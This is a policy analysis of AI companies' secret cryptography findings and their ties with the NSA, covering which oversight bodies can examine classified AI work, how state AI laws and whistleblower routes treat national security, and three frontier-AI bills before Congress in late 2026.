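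The NSA had referred to the discoveries three days earlier. It urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse said that questions about who had made it should go to the NSA.

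The British confirmation is therefore stronger evidence than a news site repeating another's story, but weaker than a separate discovery would be. GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, has codebreakers who could have checked the mathematics, but Whitehouse did not say that they had in the remarks Martin quotes. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, is not a separate source either. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that Cloudflare had been "briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal". *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) reports that he then softened his warning and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

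Still, the weaknesses almost certainly exist. If the claim were false, two competing companies and two governments would have had to mislead the public together, and the NSA would be pushing the owners of secret networks into expensive work for nothing. The companies do benefit from a discovery that makes their models look powerful, but that benefit is small compared with the risk of lying about it.

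Other parts of the statement deserve less confidence. Both companies reportedly "separately found weaknesses", but these may be different weaknesses, so the companies may not have confirmed each other's work. Without the dates, outsiders also can't judge how promptly the companies told the government.

The assurance that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public" needs to be read as carefully as the companies' denials about PRISM. It doesn't rule out a threat to governments now, or to the public in a few years. Whitehouse's remark that exploiting the weakness would remain "the domain of national security" fits this narrower reading. Officials and companies also had a reason to sound calm, because Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, had plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes that day's statements from the companies and the administration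 as coordinated.

The companies' actions are easier to assess than their assurances. They said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The move is expensive, which suggests they take the weaknesses seriously. Outsiders can check part of it, because anyone who connects to a website can see which kind of encryption the connection uses.

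The claim that the new post-quantum standards are unaffected is harder to assess, partly because there were two discoveries. On 30 November Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on two of those standards. Independent cryptographers could read that work and judged that it was not a practical threat. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, distinguishes this attack from the secret findings, which affect older methods. NIST said it remained confident in the standards, but Soghoian thinks it was probably referring only to the published attack. The public has the companies' word that the secret findings do not affect the new standards, and the NSA's conduct supports this claim, because the agency is still moving its own most sensitive networks to them.

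### Guessing which algorithm is weak

Nobody in authority would name the algorithm, so experts searched the NSA's advisory for clues. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of today's internet traffic, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The advisory listed them among the methods operators should look for, but still allowed a larger curve and RSA, an older method, for some purposes.

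Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, read the same list and was less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified the larger curve and RSA with long keys, so Hurst would expect to see them in the advisory whether or not there was a new attack. If so, that clue has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Hurst seems right about the list, but Valsorda's conclusion may be right for other reasons. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him that P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, was broken. Schneier also warned that cryptographers may call a method "broken" when an attack takes less work than it should, even if nobody yet has the resources to carry it out.

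Outsiders could check an earlier set of findings much more easily. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither threatened any system in use. Green (2026) explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify. It runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up. A computer can check a proof of it, but a human expert still has to check that it proves the right statement.

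The same distinction applies to the secret findings. If one of them is a complete attack, the companies could demonstrate it without revealing the method, by forging signatures for keys that outsiders choose. If it only reduces the computation needed for an attack that remains infeasible, they can't. In either case they could publish a digital fingerprint of their written results, a short code calculated from the text. Once they released the text, anyone could confirm that it existed when they published the fingerprint. The joint statement contains no such fingerprint.

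### Why withholding the details may still be right

The case for keeping the methods secret for now is strong. A software company can often fix a flaw in days, but replacing the encryption in banks, phones and military equipment takes years. The NSA also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. If the companies published a working method, no upgrade could protect those messages.

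Secrecy can provide a head start at most, because it probably won't last as long as the upgrade takes. If two companies could find such weaknesses within months, others can too, and the joint statement acknowledges that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

The case for withholding the algorithm's name is weaker. With the name, defenders would know what to replace first, and the public would have less reason to think that everything was broken. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that knock out important systems. But a foreign laboratory would also know exactly which algorithm to target with its models. The laboratory's advantage from learning the name shrinks as more published guesses settle on the same curves.

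Independent experts could study the findings in confidence and then say publicly whether "no immediate threat" is a fair description. A new group of 21 cryptographers has offered to advise on how to disclose such discoveries, according to CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks*. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who now know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak out.

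The joint statement also did not mention any request from the NSA to pause research. The next day Reuters reported, citing two anonymous people, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. According to the story, which Geo News ran as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), other outlets had already reported the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. VandeHei also reports the request but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The joint statement defends testing models for code-breaking ability and argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries, so someone who read only the statement would have assumed that the research was continuing.

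The NSA is considering going further, according to Reuters's sources. It has proposed that people in the AI industry should need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and that the agency should see any significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might be forbidden to see their own work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

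If the proposals take effect, the public will hear about a model's code-breaking ability only after an agency that breaks codes has seen the results. A company could still publish a reassuring statement, but a researcher there who thought it misleading might be unable to explain why without breaking the law.

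## What the ties mean for public oversight

Several bodies can examine classified ties. A researcher who is barred from telling the public about a secret test may still be able to tell an inspector general or a congressional committee. But the bodies with the best access can seldom publish what they find, and no one who is free to publish has a right to see the classified information.

### Who can examine a classified tie

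| Body | Right to information | Power to act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional intelligence and armed services committees | Briefings that the law requires; subpoenas | Withhold money, change the law | Members can rarely publish secrets |
| Inspectors general | Their agency's records; subpoenas for company documents | Recommend changes, refer crimes to prosecutors | The president can dismiss them |
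| Courts | Evidence relevant to a case | Issue binding orders | Somebody entitled to sue must do so |
| Civilian regulators | What companies volunteer or a statute requires | Fines and some orders | No general right to classified information |
| Journalists | FOIA, and what people tell them | Publish | Sources risk prison |
| Company boards | The company's own records | Refuse a contract, stop a release | Uncleared directors can't see classified work |

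By law, the president must keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, which on paper puts them in the strongest position to oversee these ties. But fewer than a tenth of the 535 members of Congress sit on the committees, and a committee can't ask about a contract it has never heard of. Guariglia (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in a June statement that secrecy keeps both lawmakers and the public from knowing when generative AI models make mistakes. This is true of most lawmakers, and a committee member who does learn of a mistake usually can't mention it in public. Both chambers have procedures for releasing secrets over the president's objection, but they have hardly ever released any this way.

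The armed services committees oversee the Department of Defense, including Cyber Command, and write the yearly defence bill. One of them used that power when it voted to limit the defence secretary's travel money until he releases the investigation into the Minab school strike.

Committees can also question the companies, but an executive order made this harder on 20 November 2026, weeks before Democrats take control of Congress. ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026) reports that the order requires contractors and subcontractors to consult the administration about inquiries from Congress and to withhold any communications that the White House considers privileged. A company that doesn't comply could lose its contracts and its eligibility for new ones. All the main frontier developers sell to the government, so the order very probably applies to them.

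*Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority* (Tillipman, 2026) argues that the order forces contractors to choose between defying the White House, which endangers their whole business, and defying Congress, which risks a contempt case later. An executive order cannot cancel a subpoena, and executive privilege is far from absolute, but a court fight over privilege could outlast a committee's inquiry. A developer's refusal to answer a committee used to suggest that it had something to hide, but the order makes silence harder to interpret because it gives even a company with nothing to hide a strong reason to refuse.

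Inspectors general are the officials most likely to discover misuse. The NSA, the Department of Defense and the intelligence community as a whole each have one, and they can read the classified logs that Anthropic says it cannot see. The defence secretary can stop the department's inspector general from investigating intelligence matters if he judges that national security requires it, but he must explain his decision to Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the department's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. Inspectors general who expect to be dismissed in the same way may avoid investigations that put their jobs at risk.

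Courts can compel the disclosure of facts that nobody else can, as they did in Anthropic's lawsuit, but only if a plaintiff can show an injury. In February 2013 the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a challenge to section 702, the surveillance statute behind PRISM. The lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not prove that the government was collecting their messages. Snowden's documents revealed PRISM less than four months later.

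Civilian regulators mostly see the public side of a developer's business. On 17 November, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the state's AI safety law, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The unit can pursue a company over the models it sells to the public, but it cannot make the NSA hand over test results.

Journalists have revealed more about these ties than any regulator has, but they depend on sources who take serious risks. Those risks grew in April 2025, when the Justice Department dropped a rule that had mostly stopped it from obtaining reporters' records in leak investigations.

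A company's board can prevent a tie by refusing the contract. Once classified work begins, the board's position is weaker. If only one or two directors hold clearances, the others have to take their word about the company's most sensitive customer.

### How AI laws treat national security work

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems that private companies or government bodies sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Act would not apply to a system that Mistral built only for France's foreign intelligence service, but it would apply to a sale of the same system to a bank.

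The exemption is for AI systems, meaning finished products, and does not mention the general-purpose models inside them. So a developer that offers such a model commercially in the EU must still follow the Act's rules for general-purpose models. For the most powerful models, these rules include assessing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. European regulators would learn about the commercial model through these duties, but probably very little about a version trained for an intelligence agency.

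California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has no blanket exemption for national security. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, but three provisions limit what it can reveal about government work:

- Its definition of "catastrophic risk" leaves out lawful activity of the federal government.
- Developers may redact their published documents to protect national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.
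- The law gives way where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

The last provision matters most. Under it, a developer that supplied a new frontier model only to the NSA could probably avoid publishing a report if the contract had a secrecy clause. Without the provision, the developer would arguably have to publish a redacted report, and even a heavily redacted one would show that the model existed.

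New York rewrote its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, including the exclusion for lawful federal activity and the right to redact. The act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

These laws would miss many abuses even without the exemptions. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both the California and New York laws require the harm to come from a single incident. An agency could use a model to build files on millions of Americans without causing deaths or property damage, so the laws would not treat the risk of such surveillance as catastrophic, whether or not it was lawful.

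### What an employee with a clearance can report

Suppose an engineer from a frontier developer working at a military command sees staff use the company's model to track Americans unlawfully. The engineer may report it to the department's inspector general, the officials who oversee the contract, a member of Congress or a manager at the company. Anyone who receives classified details must have the right clearance and a need to know, which rules out most managers and some congressional staff.

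Federal law forbids defence contractors from punishing employees for such reports. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the inspector general, and can then sue the company if the department denies relief or takes more than 210 days to decide. The statute covers contracts and grants, so it is unclear whether this protection extends to prototype agreements.

The rules differ if the engineer works for the NSA or another intelligence agency, because the law on defence contractors excludes most disclosures about intelligence work. A separate law provides a slower route to Congress:

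1. The employee takes an "urgent concern", such as a serious breach of law in an intelligence activity, to an inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible.
3. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.

An employee who wants to contact the committees directly must first tell the inspector general and follow the agency head's instructions on handling the secrets. The agency's leadership can therefore delay or block a complaint. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general found the complaint credible. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it after the Justice Department advised that it was not an urgent concern. The committees received it 44 days after the officer filed it, instead of within 21, and only because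 the inspector general had told them it existed.

The law also forbids agencies to punish contractors' employees for using this route, including by taking away their clearances. But an employee who suffers reprisals has to rely mainly on officials inside the government for a remedy. Courts seldom second-guess a decision to revoke a clearance because of a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, and an engineer who loses a clearance usually loses the job that required it.

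Telling a reporter instead is illegal. Federal law makes it a crime to disclose classified information about communications intelligence, the NSA's main work, and a defendant can't escape conviction by showing that the disclosure served the public.

The state law SB 53 protects employees responsible for safety who warn the authorities that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, but it doesn't permit them to reveal federal secrets. A federal draft from June 2026 would also ban retaliation against whistleblowers, according to a question-and-answer document from Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a Democrat from Massachusetts. None of these rules provides a clear route for an employee who thinks, because of a classified test, that a public safety claim is misleading. The employee could tell an inspector general, but an inspector general oversees the agency, not the company's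 statements to its customers.

### Buying, testing and restricting the same product

An agency that uses a model wants early access and few refusals. The agency's testers, however, should not care whether the model passes their tests. If the agency also breaks into foreign networks, it benefits when few others have a model that can find the flaws it exploits. Each aim is reasonable alone, but together they could lead officials to recommend that the public wait for a model their own colleagues are already using.

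The NSA uses models and decides which are "covered" under the June executive order, but the Commerce Department issued the 12 June directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, so no single agency has all three roles. Parts of the NSA also lost access, which counts against the simplest suspicion, that officials restrict models to keep them for the NSA. But the president directs both agencies, and the executive order lets the government help choose who gets a covered model first.

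Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, now works on frontier AI policy at OpenAI. On the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, he argued that classifying the tests and centralising oversight within the intelligence community was setting up "a potentially very bad future where access to frontier models is gated" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI*, 2026). Part of the danger, on this view, is that officials who control access to the best models could keep an advantage over everyone else.

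Ball works for OpenAI, which would profit from fewer restrictions on releases, so the warning fits the company's interests. But OpenAI also sells to the government and has little to gain from offending the officials who review its models. Later events partly supported the warning. Within days of the article, OpenAI limited its next model to government-approved users at the White House's request. But the restrictions on Anthropic's models ended after 18 days, far short of a permanent monopoly.

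Secrecy also removes an ordinary check on rule-making. Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments on it. Ropes & Gray noted that the NSA's classified criteria will not go through that process, and that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets them.

The opposing case rests on expertise and facilities as much as on threat intelligence. Testing whether a model can break into a classified network requires a secure facility and cleared staff who know how to attack such networks. A civilian body would need years to acquire both. The department took 18 months to vet Anthropic for its facility clearance, and a new tester would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the agencies and the developers.

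This is a good argument for having the NSA run tests of hacking ability, where it has few equals. It is weaker for other dangers. The Energy Department's civilian laboratories have secure buildings and nuclear weapons experts, and the department has worked with Anthropic on nuclear risks since 2024. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would let intelligence and defence agencies, including the NSA, contribute their skills without applying the rules themselves. They would work with NIST, the national laboratories and health agencies to set a published scale of hazard levels, and independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards.

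### Remedies that would add public evidence

Publishing more contract terms would probably produce the most new evidence about the ties themselves. The text of OpenAI's defence agreements could settle whether the company accepted "minimal refusal rates" and whether its assurance about the NSA is contractually binding, though not whether anybody obeys the terms. Officials would have to redact some technical details, but clauses restricting how an agency may use a model rarely reveal a target or a method.

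Short public summaries of classified tests would help most with safety claims. A summary could name the model and the agencies involved and state whether the model was "covered", what kinds of ability the agencies tested and whether they asked for a delay. It need not include any of the test tasks. Yearly totals would reveal less but be safer. The intelligence agencies already publish the number of foreigners they target under section 702, which shows that they can release statistics about secret work. The June memorandum provides only for publishing test methods.

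Independent evaluators with security clearances would improve the tests more than they would improve the public record. They could catch an agency's errors and tell Congress about them, but outsiders would learn nothing unless the evaluators could publish at least a conclusion. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If the auditors' reports went only to the task force, the public would know no more than it does now.

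Cooling-off periods would add the least to public evidence, though they could reduce favours between former colleagues. Existing law restricts senior officials from lobbying their former departments for a year or more, but doesn't stop them from joining a supplier's board. Nakasone left the NSA in February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. A one-year ban on such jobs would have delayed his appointment and Driscoll's. It would also remove useful evidence, because appointments are among the few ties that companies announce. Publishing waivers would restore some of that evidence. The June memorandum takes the opposite approach and proposes a reserve of private-sector AI experts to help the government when needed. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) raises the question of whether companies that want defence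 and intelligence business will be expected to join it.

### The three bills in Congress

| Bill | Who would test models | Main power | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Emergency orders against dangerous models | Original in House committees since July; since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Approval required before release | Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December |
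| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards; the commerce secretary can block a release | Discussion draft |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the original FRONTIER Act was referred to committees on 23 July, and Targeted News Service published Schiff's announcement. Hashim and colleagues say that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and that the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

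The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create much new public evidence about commercial models. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier to assess them at least every six months. A company would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each assessment. Officials who thought a redaction too broad could ask an under secretary of commerce to review it.

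Under the bill, a developer would hire its own verifier, much as the Gujarat factories hired their auditors. The bill has some safeguards against the same result. Verifiers would have to show they are independent of the AI industry, and the under secretary could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, like the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

The same text is much weaker on intelligence work. It excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, as California's law does. A developer could postpone its public report on a model it supplies under national security secrecy if it sent the report to the under secretary. It could wait until it deployed the model without those restrictions, which might never happen. Verifiers' reports held by the under secretary would be exempt from FOIA, so journalists could not sue for the missing passages. Public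 reports would not have to disclose government customers.

The bill could reveal more about government restrictions on models. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that an emergency order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it, and that Congress would receive every order. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the commerce secretary made a new finding. No federal official could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. But the Commerce Department based its June directive on export-control law and might be able to use that law again by giving a different reason.

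Under MONITOR's approval system, a developer would need approval to release an advanced model, so a release would be a clear sign that the model had passed a review. Today, a staged release may reflect only the company's own caution. Outsiders would still need the reviewer's reasons to know how much weight to give the approval.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release. They would be harder for a company to mislead than visiting auditors, and they would work for the Commerce Department, not an intelligence agency. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "increased transparency from frontier labs", which is different from publishing the evaluators' findings. Hashim and colleagues say most of the act's measures would take effect only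 after 18 months.

Unpassed bills lapse when the current session of Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The yearly defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades, may be a quicker route for the simpler remedies. It could require publication of the limits that AI contracts place on use, or of the number of models the NSA has tested.
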